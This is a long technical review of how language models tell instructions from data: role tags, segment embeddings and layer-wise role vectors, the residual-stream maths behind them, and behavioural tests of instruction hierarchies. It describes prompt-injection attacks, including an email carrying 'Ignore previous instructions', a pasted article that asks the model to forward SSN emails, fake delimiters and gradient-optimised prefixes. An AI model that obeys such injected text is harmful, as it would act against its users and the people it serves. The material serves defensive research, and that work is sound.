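# Do role and source markers in a prompt survive through a language model's layers and govern its behavior?

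## How a prompt marks where each piece of text came from

A large language model takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants, and agents that can also browse the web or send mail, assemble that sequence from several sources: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, documents that software has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. All of it reaches the model as one string, so developers add role markers, which are input signals that show where each piece of text came from. The sources deserve different degrees of trust. An assistant should carry out its user's request but not a command that a stranger has placed in an email. The software that builds the prompt usually has information about the source of each piece of text. It is harder to establish whether that information survives inside the model and governs what the model does.

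### An email with a command in it

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, illustrate the danger of an attacker's instructions with a user who asks an assistant to summarize the unread emails in an inbox. One email is ordinary. The other, sent by an attacker, contains the phrase "Ignore previous instructions" followed by the attacker's own command, and the model replies that there are no new emails. If the assistant fetches mail through a tool (a program that the model can call), the model receives roughly the following.

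| Stretch of the sequence, in order | Who wrote the words | Role tag around it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions for the email assistant | The developer | system |
| Request for a summary of unread mail | The user | user |
| Call to the mail program | The model | assistant |
| An ordinary email | A colleague | tool |
| An email with a command in it | The attacker | tool |
| The start of the reply, still empty | The model, from this point on | assistant |

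Both emails are inside one tool message. The tag around that message distinguishes them from the user's request but doesn't show which email came from the colleague and which from the attacker.

A chat template fixes the form of these tags. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the template of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. Each message opens with a header, which consists of a special token (a vocabulary entry that the developers reserve for this purpose), the name of the role as an ordinary word, and a second special token. The message follows the header, and another special token closes it. Content tokens are the tokens of the message itself, not those of the role tag around it.

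Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that gets a model to treat it as an instruction. The email is an indirect injection because the attacker never talks to the model and only plants text where the model will read it. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. Kariyappa and Suh formalize the indirect case. The model receives an instruction I and data D, to which the attacker has added an adversarial part D′, made up of a prefix and the attacker's own instruction I′. A function A(O, I) scores from 0 to 1 how well the output O follows I. The attacker wants A(O, I′) to be high, while the defender wants to keep A(O, I) high and still get good answers when there is no attack.

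Much of the attack's success depends on the prefix. Some attackers write it by hand. It may tell the model to ignore what came before, imitate a break in the text with escaped characters, or supply a fake answer to the user's request so that the injected command looks like the next request. Other attackers compute the prefix. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts from random tokens and swaps them step by step to lower −log p(O | I + D + prefix + I′), which raises the probability of the output the attacker wants. The resulting prefix may make no sense to a human reader.

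The usual defense, called an instruction hierarchy, ranks the sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines a message's role as its source. The roles are system (OpenAI itself), developer, user, assistant and tool. The application sets the role, and the model never generates it. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them.

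### Where the tag and the origin come apart

A role tag marks where a piece of text came from, but it can be wrong or too coarse. *Provenance* means the text's true origin, as far as the software that builds the prompt can identify it. In an example from OpenAI's specification, a user pastes an article on productivity into the chat and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the article is a command to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to an outside address. The software can identify only that the text came through the user's input box, so it tags the text as user. Under the specification, the model should notice the odd line and ask about it. It can do this only from the wording, so paying attention to wording is not necessarily a mistake.

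Developers may send "assistant" messages that no model wrote. The specification describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". In some experiments, the task goes in the system message and the material to be processed goes in the user message, so the user tag contains only data.

A span of text also has an *assigned role*, which is whether the user wants it followed as an instruction or processed as data. If a user asks the assistant to follow the steps on a company wiki page, the page arrives in a tool message, but the user wants the model to act on it. If a user pastes a letter full of requests and asks for a translation, the letter arrives in a user message, but the model should not act on any of those requests. Varying the assigned role in an experiment therefore does not by itself test the effect of the tag.

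### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the relevant experiments use, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The same token always gets the same row, so the word "forward" in the attacker's email starts out with the same vector it would have in the user's request.

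These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a weight for every token that it may draw on, and brings in a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream (Kariyappa and Suh speak of the "intermediate token representation"). If x(i, j) is the vector of token i as it enters layer j, then

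x(i, j+1) = x(i, j) + the output of layer j at token i.

After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

In chat models, a token can draw on earlier tokens through attention but not on later ones. An opening tag can therefore affect every token of its message, while a closing tag can affect only what comes after the message. In an ordinary model, the content tokens of the email enter the first layer with no information about their role. They can pick it up only through attention, from the tag or from the words before them.

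### Four ways to mark a source

**Role tags and delimiters** put extra tokens around a message without changing the content tokens. They began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, recall that in 2020 a user who sent GPT-3 a bare question might get another question back, because the model continued the text. People learned to type "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. With ChatGPT in 2022, the software inserted the tags itself, and users could not edit them. Tool tags were added next, for the results of function calls, and later reasoning tags, for a model's private working, but nobody designed the set as a security system.

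Wu and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. Because only a few tokens carry the signal, they expect it to fade when the message is long, such as a whole novel. This conjecture is their reason for trying a different method. They also point out that attackers can find out what the delimiters are and write them into their own text.

**Segment embeddings** mark every token. The idea comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT*, a language model from Google that had to judge, as part of its training, whether one sentence really followed another. Devlin and colleagues separated the two sentences with a special token and, in addition, added a learned vector to each token, one vector for sentence A and another for sentence B:

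input vector = token vector + segment vector + position vector.

Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019), in *TransferTransfo*, also used segment vectors in a chatbot, to distinguish sentences describing the speaker's assigned personality, the first speaker's utterances and the second speaker's utterances. *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) gave early evidence that such a signal lasts through a model's layers. It rewrote BERT's computation as a sum and found that the output partly preserved the segment vectors, which shifted all of a sentence's tokens in the same direction. But BERT was trained with these vectors from the start and its tokens attend to both earlier and later text, so the result does not directly apply to chat models.

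Those models mostly relied on tags instead. Wu and colleagues brought the segment vector back in 2024 as Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE, this time to express rank. Each token m has a label h(m), which is 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output, and the label picks a row from a small second table:

input vector of token m = token table[token m] + segment table[h(m)].

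The model learns the second table during fine-tuning, along with its other weights. The table holds one vector per role, so four roles with vectors of 4,096 numbers add 16,384 parameters. Every data token's embedding shifts by the same amount in the same direction.

**Rotation** also changes the vector of every data token, but by a different route. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, wanted two distinct vectors for each word, one for its use in an instruction and one for its use in data. Learning a full second table would double the size of the embedding layer, and it would take a great deal of training text with a role label on each token, which ordinary web text lacks. So they compute the second vector from the first by a fixed rotation of 90 degrees. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs, swaps each pair and flips one sign:

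(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃).

A token with the vector (3, 1, −2, 5) in an instruction has the vector (−1, 3, −5, −2) in data. The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since their position-by-position products sum to zero (−3 + 3 + 10 − 10 = 0). Unlike the ISE offset, the difference between the two vectors depends on the token. The method adds no parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to learn what rotated vectors mean. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on one model, and 90 degrees worked best. Special tokens are not rotated, so the ASIDE models in these experiments also have tags.

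**A role vector at every layer** is the proposal of Kariyappa and Suh, who call it Augmented Intermediate Representations, or AIR. They suspect that a signal which enters only at the bottom loses force on the way up. AIR gives each layer j its own small table S(j), with one learned vector per privilege level, and adds the right vector to the residual stream before the layer does its work:

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + S(j)[k(i)],

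where k(i) is the privilege level of token i. It adds one more such vector after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three levels that makes (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 parameters, about 0.005 percent of the model. Kariyappa and Suh compare the step with the history of position signals, which early models added once at the input and many later ones apply inside the attention of every layer. They report fewer successful gradient-based attacks than with delimiters or ISE, though such gains also depend on how one trains the model.

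### Who sets the marker, and who can fake it

| Method | Where the signal enters | Levels in the published design | Can outside text imitate the signal itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role tags | Extra tokens around the message | One per role | Yes, if the software fails to filter typed tags |
| ISE | Every token, at the input | System, user, data, output | No |
| ASIDE | Every data token, at the input | Instruction, data | No |
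| AIR | Every token, at every layer | Instruction, data, response | No |

In all four cases the software around the model sets the marker. Tags are part of the same input as the text they mark, so providers sanitize what people type to keep the two distinct. According to Ye and colleagues, someone who types a reasoning tag into Claude, Anthropic's assistant, cannot produce the real tag; the model might see three ordinary tokens instead. People who run a model on their own machine don't face this filter. No filter stops an attacker from writing "User:" in plain letters, or a sentence claiming that the user wrote what follows.

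ISE, ASIDE and AIR use a second channel. Alongside the tokens, the software passes a list of numeric labels, one per token, which no string of characters can alter. In the email client that Zverev and colleagues describe, all mail gets the data label, and nothing a sender writes can prevent the rotation. This improves security, but it guarantees the label only at the input, not in later layers. It also depends on splitting the text correctly. If a user pastes an attacker's email into the request box, it gets labeled as an instruction. The published designs also use coarse labels. AIR, as Kariyappa and Suh tested it, puts system and user text on the same level, so its labels cannot settle a conflict between a developer and a user.

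### Three separate questions

A simple classifier called a linear probe can test whether information about the marker survives into deeper layers. For example, if a probe can identify the word "forward" in the attacker's email as part of a tool message, using only the residual stream vector at that word twenty layers up, the information has survived to that point. The choice of training examples matters because user messages in ordinary conversations also have a typical style, and a probe trained on them may pick up that style and miss the tag.

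A successful probe shows that a token's vector contains role information, but not that later layers use it. The vector holds thousands of numbers, and much of what can be extracted from it may not affect the reply. Testing whether the model uses the role requires changing the part of the vector that carries it, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the output changes. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model could leave the email's tokens unmarked and attend to the tag when it writes its answer, or it could store the role in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. The need to test presence and use separately is clearest in AIR, which adds the role vector again before every layer. This guarantees that a marker is present at every depth, but doesn't show whether the model follows it.

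A model may use the role tag in everyday conversations, where the tag and the wording point to the same source, yet follow the wording when they conflict. Both could influence how the model reads the text, with the wording having the stronger effect. Changing the tag would then alter the output in many tests, but an email that sounded enough like the user could still pass as the user's. Attackers try to create this conflict. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that "Tags are provider-controlled; style is attacker-controlled," and argues that style prevails when the two conflict.

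We can't tell which of these possibilities is true from the model's replies alone. If moving a command from the user message to the tool message leaves the output unchanged, the model may have misidentified the role, or it may have identified the role correctly but not followed the hierarchy. Ye and colleagues make this point about earlier behavioral studies, and it matters because the two failures need different fixes. Good behavior is also ambiguous. A model that refuses to upload a file of passwords may have identified the request as coming from a web page, or it may have learned from many similar requests in training to refuse them wherever they appear. In the second case, a command unlike anything in the training data could succeed from inside the same tool message.

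## What the architecture allows to persist

A segment embedding enters a model at the input, and dozens of layers then write to the same vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the residual stream as a channel through which a model's parts communicate. The stream's arithmetic partly determines what can happen to a marker as it passes through the layers. Information from a role tag can also reach deep layers by another path, because later tokens can attend to the tag itself.

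### The marker as one term in a sum

Take a single content token. Let e be its token vector, m the marker, and u₁, u₂, … the vectors that the attention and feed-forward parts add in turn. After n updates the residual stream at that token is

x = e + m + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

To remove m, some layer has to write −m. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes from this additive structure that a signal written at one layer reaches all later ones intact. That is too strong, because the later updates themselves depend on m. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, makes this objection to a whole family of arguments about the residual stream. If we run the same words with and without the marker, and write u′ for the updates in the marked run, the two vectors differ by

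m + (u₁′ − u₁) + (u₂′ − u₂) + … + (uₙ′ − uₙ).

The extra terms may strengthen the marker, turn it into a signal in some other direction, or cancel it, and we can't determine which from the sum alone.

Later layers can cancel what earlier layers wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output b of one attention head in the first layer of a four-layer model. They measured how much of b remained in the residual stream a with the ratio (a·b)/(b·b), which is 1 when b is fully present and 0 when none of it is left. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 in the third, where six of the eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to b. When they hid b from those heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were reacting to b. This result covers only one head in one small model. There is no obvious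 reason for training to erase a role marker that later layers need, though it might erase one whose content earlier layers had already used.

### A small share can still be readable

Even without cancellation, the marker becomes a smaller part of the vector as the vector grows. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L updates each have length 1 and point in independent random directions, their sum has a length of about √L. The length can grow faster in real models, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites measurements in which it rises exponentially from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the updates shrink sharply relative to the vector near the middle of the network and become large again only in the last few layers, so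 much of the dilution probably happens in the first half.

Suppose the marker has length 1 and the updates sum to a vector of length 20. Llama-3.1-8B makes 64 updates, so they would sum to that length if each had length 2.5 and they were all perpendicular (2.5 × √64 = 20). If we ignore the token vector, which is small by comparison, the marker accounts for 1/(1 + 400), or about 0.25 percent, of the squared length.

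A detector can still find the marker by measuring x only along the marker's direction. If the updates spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, each direction gets a 4,096th of their squared length, so the scatter along any one direction is 20/√4,096 ≈ 0.31. Unmarked tokens then score 0 on average and marked tokens score 1, with a scatter of 0.31 around each average. A threshold at 0.5 is 1.6 standard deviations from each average. If the scatter is normally distributed, about 94.5 percent of tokens fall on the correct side.

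| Total length of the updates | Marker's share of squared length | Scatter along the marker's direction | Tokens classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99% | 0.16 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.31 | 94.5% |
| 40 | 0.06% | 0.63 | 78.8% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 1.25 | 65.5% |

Rescaling the vector doesn't change these percentages. Most current models normalize a copy of the residual stream before each layer reads it, which shrinks the marker and the scatter by the same factor. The design in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also scales both equally, because it divides the stream by the square root of the number of updates so far to keep its length steady. With a segment embedding, however, averaging over four tokens with independent scatter would reduce the scatter to 0.16 and raise the accuracy to 99.9 percent.

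The assumption that the updates spread evenly fails in real models. According to the *Primer*, a few dimensions are outliers, and the vectors of unrelated tokens tend to point the same way. This unevenness can make a marker harder or easier to read, depending on the direction measured. Suppose a marker has a component of 0.6 along a noisy direction with a scatter of 5, and a component of 0.8 along a quiet direction with a scatter of 0.2. Measuring along the marker's own direction detects it with 57 percent accuracy, barely better than chance, while measuring along the quiet direction alone gives 97.7 percent. A trained probe can find the quiet direction, and in principle a later layer can too. A marker's share of squared length is therefore a poor guide to whether it is readable, and we can learn how far segment embeddings fade only by measuring them.

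AIR avoids the dilution by renewing the role vector before each layer, much as most models renew position information. But a typical model looks up a token's identity only once, as Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues point out in *TIDE* (2026), and a segment embedding is also looked up only once.

Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes several parallel residual streams that each layer mixes with a matrix of non-negative weights, whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Mixing can change the marker's weight in any one stream, but because the columns sum to 1, it preserves the total across streams, so the argument still holds for their average. The argument doesn't hold for a design proposed by the team behind the Kimi models, which replaces the sum with a weighted choice among earlier layers' outputs, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks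 at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. The weights are learned, so a deep layer might draw heavily on an early signal or hardly at all.

### Looking up the tag

With role tags, the content tokens don't need to carry the role themselves. At every layer, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its residual stream. How much a token attends to an earlier position depends on how well its query matches that position's key, and the token receives that position's value. The tag has a key and a value at every layer, so a later token at layer 25 can read from the tag's layer 25 representation even if no content token has kept a copy of the role.

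But a tag is only useful if the model can bind it to the right span. The model first has to recognize the tag, since the role's name in a Llama 3 header is an ordinary word like "tool", which could also appear in an email. It then has to link each content token to the most recent opening tag, ignoring any earlier tags and the text in between.

Recovering a word's role is harder at the position where the model writes its reply, because the most recent tag before that position is the assistant's. If the reply draws on the word "forward" in the attacker's email, the model has to use the role of that word rather than the assistant's role. Attention adds values together, so combining the values of "forward" and the tool tag doesn't preserve the link between them. A lower layer could copy the role from the tag to "forward", in which case content tokens would carry the role after all. Alternatively,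 the tag and the word could both carry a shared label, such as "fourth message", which a later layer matches. A segment embedding makes both mechanisms unnecessary because it labels each token at the input.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies a closely related task. Its sequences consist of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model must give the bit from the most recent "write", whatever came in between. A two-layer transformer can in theory do this perfectly. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on sequences of 512 symbols were nearly always right, but they made occasional errors, both when the last "write" was far away and when it was close. None of the remedies they tried removed these errors entirely. An older kind of network, which reads one symbol at a time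 and updates a memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

One cause they discuss is dilution of attention. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a matching score. If the tag scores 8 points above every other token, its weight among 500 others is e⁸/(e⁸ + 500), or 86 percent. Among 10,000 others it is 23 percent, and among 100,000 it is 3 percent. If the score advantage has a ceiling and the content tokens don't store the role early on, this gives some support to Wu and colleagues' conjecture that a tag's signal fades in a long message. Finding a role tag may well be easier than the artificial task, because special tokens are rare and distinctive, but a model that can represent the right lookup may not perform it every time.

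### Different prompts leave different internal states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model almost never loses information about its prompt. The theorem covers models that read from left to right, consist of smooth functions, start with random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and are trained for a finite number of gradient steps. In such a model, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one.

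The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so either it is zero for all weights or the weights that make it zero have no volume. The first case is impossible because the distance is nonzero when the weights are set so that an attention head attends to the first position where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different final vectors with probability one. The last step shows that gradient descent can't map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so training doesn't make the vectors identical either.

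Suppose the attacker's email appears in a user message in one prompt and in a tool message in another. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "forward" is the last-token vector of the prompt cut off after that word. The two shortened prompts have different opening tags, so the vectors at "forward" and at every later token differ too. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) states that the last-token result extends to all positions. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) finds only two possibilities for each layer: either some pair of prompts produces the same vector whatever the weights are, or such collisions occur for practically no weights. The input embeddings illustrate the first possibility, since "forward" starts with the same vector under either tag. One layer of attention is enough for the second possibility to hold instead.

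Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts with one another in trained models, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Von Strauss found similar growth and traced it to the vectors getting longer. Relative to vector length, the gaps were about the same at all depths, so the larger distances don't show that deep layers separate prompts better.

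They also reconstructed prompts from internal vectors, using an algorithm that works from left to right. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one, added to the text recovered so far, reproduces the observed vector. It exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small. The algorithm would recover a role tag in the same way, but from the vectors at the tag's own position. Its success therefore doesn't show that content tokens hold the role in a form that other parts of the model can use.

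The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded the internal vectors to 8 bits, and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, for certain pairs of different sequences, the final vectors get closer as the sequences get longer, until rounding makes them equal.

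Very close vectors can still carry a usable difference. Jaiswal and colleagues compared sentences that differed in only one token, such as 1847 in place of 1851, in a one-billion-parameter model. The two vectors at that token were almost the same through most of the layers, but in many pairs they moved apart again in the last layers. Since everything before the token was identical, that late difference can only have come from the tiny earlier one. The model had therefore kept the distinction in these pairs, although the paper concludes that such a distinction is lost for good once the middle layers erase it.

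When two prompts differ in a role tag, the model's internal vectors almost certainly differ too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from these vectors to the probabilities of the next token. The model therefore uses the tag in a weak sense, because changing it changes those probabilities, though perhaps only in the tenth decimal place. These results leave open how easily later layers can read the difference and how much it changes the output.

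How prominent a signal looks does not show whether it persists through the layers or governs the model's behavior. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) identified the 128 directions in a middle layer of Mistral-7B, an open model, along which small changes most affected the prediction error. These directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the measured sensitivity. Yet deleting everything along them at the last token shifted the next-token probabilities by only 0.06 nats (a unit for the distance between two distributions), while deleting everything else shifted them by at least 5 nats. In GPT-2 models the pattern was reversed.

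### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) seem to contradict all this in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They argue that a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same vector space can't recover provenance perfectly, and that no defense inside such a model can guarantee protection against prompt injection.

Their starting point is a standard formula. Suppose that a vector is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

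(1 − TV)/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Say that vectors fall into three regions, A, B and C. Trusted text lands there with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, untrusted text with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.6 + 0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, and the best error rate is 20 percent. The classifier guesses "trusted" in A, "untrusted" in C, and tosses a coin in B. The marker of length 1 from the earlier example has a TV of 0.89 when the updates have length 20, which gives an error of 5.5 percent, the complement of 94.5.

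Untrusted text has to influence the reply through attention, or the model couldn't say anything about an email. An attacker can also write the same request in endless ways, using other languages, encodings or meaningless suffixes, and training covers only finitely many of them. Pant and colleagues infer their theorem, which is that nothing within the model can guarantee that decisions such as whether to refuse or call a tool will depend only on what the untrusted text means.

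The weak point is the claim that vectors from trusted and untrusted text overlap. This is proven for input embeddings, since the word "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it, but it is only assumed for deeper layers. If the software filters out typed tags and labels every source correctly, the same sequence of tokens can't end in a trusted word in one prompt and an untrusted word in another. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the resulting vectors then never coincide, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 1 and the best possible error is zero. The assumption therefore fails in the idealized case, but this is no practical reassurance, because reaching zero error would take exact arithmetic and a classifier of unlimited complexity. The overlap does occur when labels are wrong. If a user pastes in an attacker's email, the same tokens could have come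 from either person, and no classifier can tell which.

Even the proven part of Pant and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to disjoint input embeddings. ASIDE gives "the" one of two vectors depending on its role, and Pant and colleagues accept that this avoids their theorem. But they ask for a provenance tag that survives all layers unaltered, which ASIDE doesn't guarantee. An ISE offset also gives "the" different vectors for different roles, so their first lemma doesn't apply to it either.

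The point about endless rewordings applies to anything a model learns from examples, not just provenance. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a given model will fail or how often. Within those limits, the theorem is a good reason not to rely on training alone. It explicitly excludes designs that enforce the separation outside the model.

To support the assumption about deep layers, Pant and colleagues ran 300 system prompts from public collections and 300 user messages from the UltraChat conversation dataset through Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the vectors over each text and compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.61 at layer 0, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. In their reading, the model partly separates instructions from user text in its early-middle layers but then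 fails to maintain that separation.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of a marker. System prompts and user questions differ in subject, length and style, and the value of 0.61 at layer 0, before any attention, must come from word choice. The later rise and fall could just as easily reflect how the model processes topics as how it handles roles. A value below the maximum also doesn't prove that the groups overlap, since two groups that share no points can score well below it if each is widely scattered. To measure what the marker contributes, an experiment has to hold the words fixed and change only the role.

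## Behavioral tests that change only the role marker

Researchers can test whether a model uses role markers by placing the same command, word for word, in different roles and comparing the outputs. If an assistant forwards an email when the request is in the user message but not when it is in a tool message, the change of role affected its behavior. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal vectors, so researchers can use it on commercial models as well as open ones.

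Moving a command between the system and user messages usually changes more than the role tag. System text comes before user text, so the command's position and the text around it also change, and the model may be responding to those changes. If the model behaves the same way after the move, we can't tell whether it misread the role or read it correctly and obeyed the command anyway.

### The separation score

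Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned this design into a number. They treat a model g as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data. For a task s, data d and an unrelated test command x, the separation score is the average of

D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)),

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score 0, because it would receive the same string either way.

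Nobody can compute this average exactly, since a model has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore pair each test command with a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the command and very unlikely otherwise. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the test command is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." The witness is "murder". The practical version of the score is

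separation score = (commands obeyed in the instructions but not in the data) / (commands obeyed in the instructions).

Suppose a model obeys 70 of 100 test commands when they appear in the instructions, and 28 of those 70 when they appear in the data. Its score is (70 − 28)/70 = 0.6. The 30 commands it didn't obey in the instructions don't count, because ignoring them in the data might only reflect a lack of ability. A separate utility score gives the share obeyed in the instructions, here 0.7.

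The SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?") dataset has 9,160 items built from 30 kinds of task and 100 handwritten test commands. The system message holds the instructions and the user message holds the data. The test command appears at the start or end of either message, chosen at random.

| Model | Separation score | Separation score with the best prompt | Utility score without that prompt |
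|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Zephyr (7B) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Starling (7B) | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The low scores don't show that these models fail to recognize roles. Developers train chat models to answer users, so a model that reports the sentiment and then answers the question about crows may have read the user tag correctly. GPT-4's score rose from 0.21 to 0.95 when a different prompt told it to treat the user's text only as data and put written labels around both parts. GPT-4 could evidently tell the two parts apart, at least with the labels, although Zverev and colleagues caution that it had helped write the dataset.

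High scores don't show that a model uses role tags either. The Gemma models and Starling had no separate system role, so the experimenters typed "System prompt:" and "User prompt:" in plain text. One of these models got the highest score without a special prompt, even though it had no special tokens to separate the two parts. It also obeyed the fewest test commands in the instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate the two parts better because they struggle to do two tasks at once.

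Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 0.38 to 0.96, but their average utility fell from 0.68 to 0.50. Zverev and colleagues later used the same score as their main measure when evaluating ASIDE, the method that rotates the vectors of data tokens.

### Conflicts over simple formatting demands

A model can follow some pairs of instructions at once, such as classifying a text and answering a question about crows. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used pairs of demands that no response can satisfy together. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs, such as English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. One demand went in the system message, and the other went in the user message with the task. Each pair was tested again with the two demands swapped, for a total of 1,200 test items. A program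 checked which demand each response met.

To compare role tags with other signs of authority, they also put both demands in a single user message and attributed them to sources of different social standing: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90 percent of experts and a minority. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, extended this social test to two Llama models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model met the demand that should have taken priority.

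| Model | One demand, no conflict | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
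| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped, but GPT-4o still reached only 63.8 percent. The content of the demands also mattered. When both demands were in the user message and neither was marked as having priority, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals and texts of at least ten sentences to short ones.

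Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more reliably to familiar social authority than to role tags, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. They gave each demand the higher standing equally often, so a model that ignored the social cue and always met exactly one demand would score 50 percent. GPT-4o mini's scores are clear evidence of deference because they are all above 50 percent, but Qwen's 34.2 percent for the CEO is not. Geng and colleagues also never set a social cue directly against a role tag in the same prompt.

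The scores for system over user are more striking because most are far below 50 percent, so something favored the user's demand. It could have been the user tag or the demand's position, which was later and next to the task.

Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the conflict in 15.9 percent of cases. In half of those it still met only the user's demand, and in a fifth it met only the system's. It had detected the conflict, but it may have failed to identify which demand had priority. When GPT-4o mentioned a conflict, it almost never met the user's demand, but in about half of those cases it met neither demand.

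### A control for position

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, addressed the problem of order. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands and ran each pair in two versions. In one, the first demand was in the system message and the second in the user message. In the other, both were in the user message. They then computed

role effect = share following the system's demand − share following the first demand when both come from the user.

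If a model follows the first demand 40 percent of the time when both demands come from the user, but 10 percent of the time when the first comes from the system, the effect is −0.30. If the role marker has no influence on which demand the model follows, the effect should be near zero, even if the model tends to follow earlier or later text.

The largest effect among the eight models was +0.45, for Gemma-4-31B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had +0.20 and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B had +0.19. Two models were near zero, including Gemma-3-27B at +0.02. A sound measure should give a near-zero result for Gemma-3-27B, because its chat template has no system role and puts system text in the user's turn. Qwen2.5-7B had −0.15, and the two Llama models had −0.26 and −0.29.

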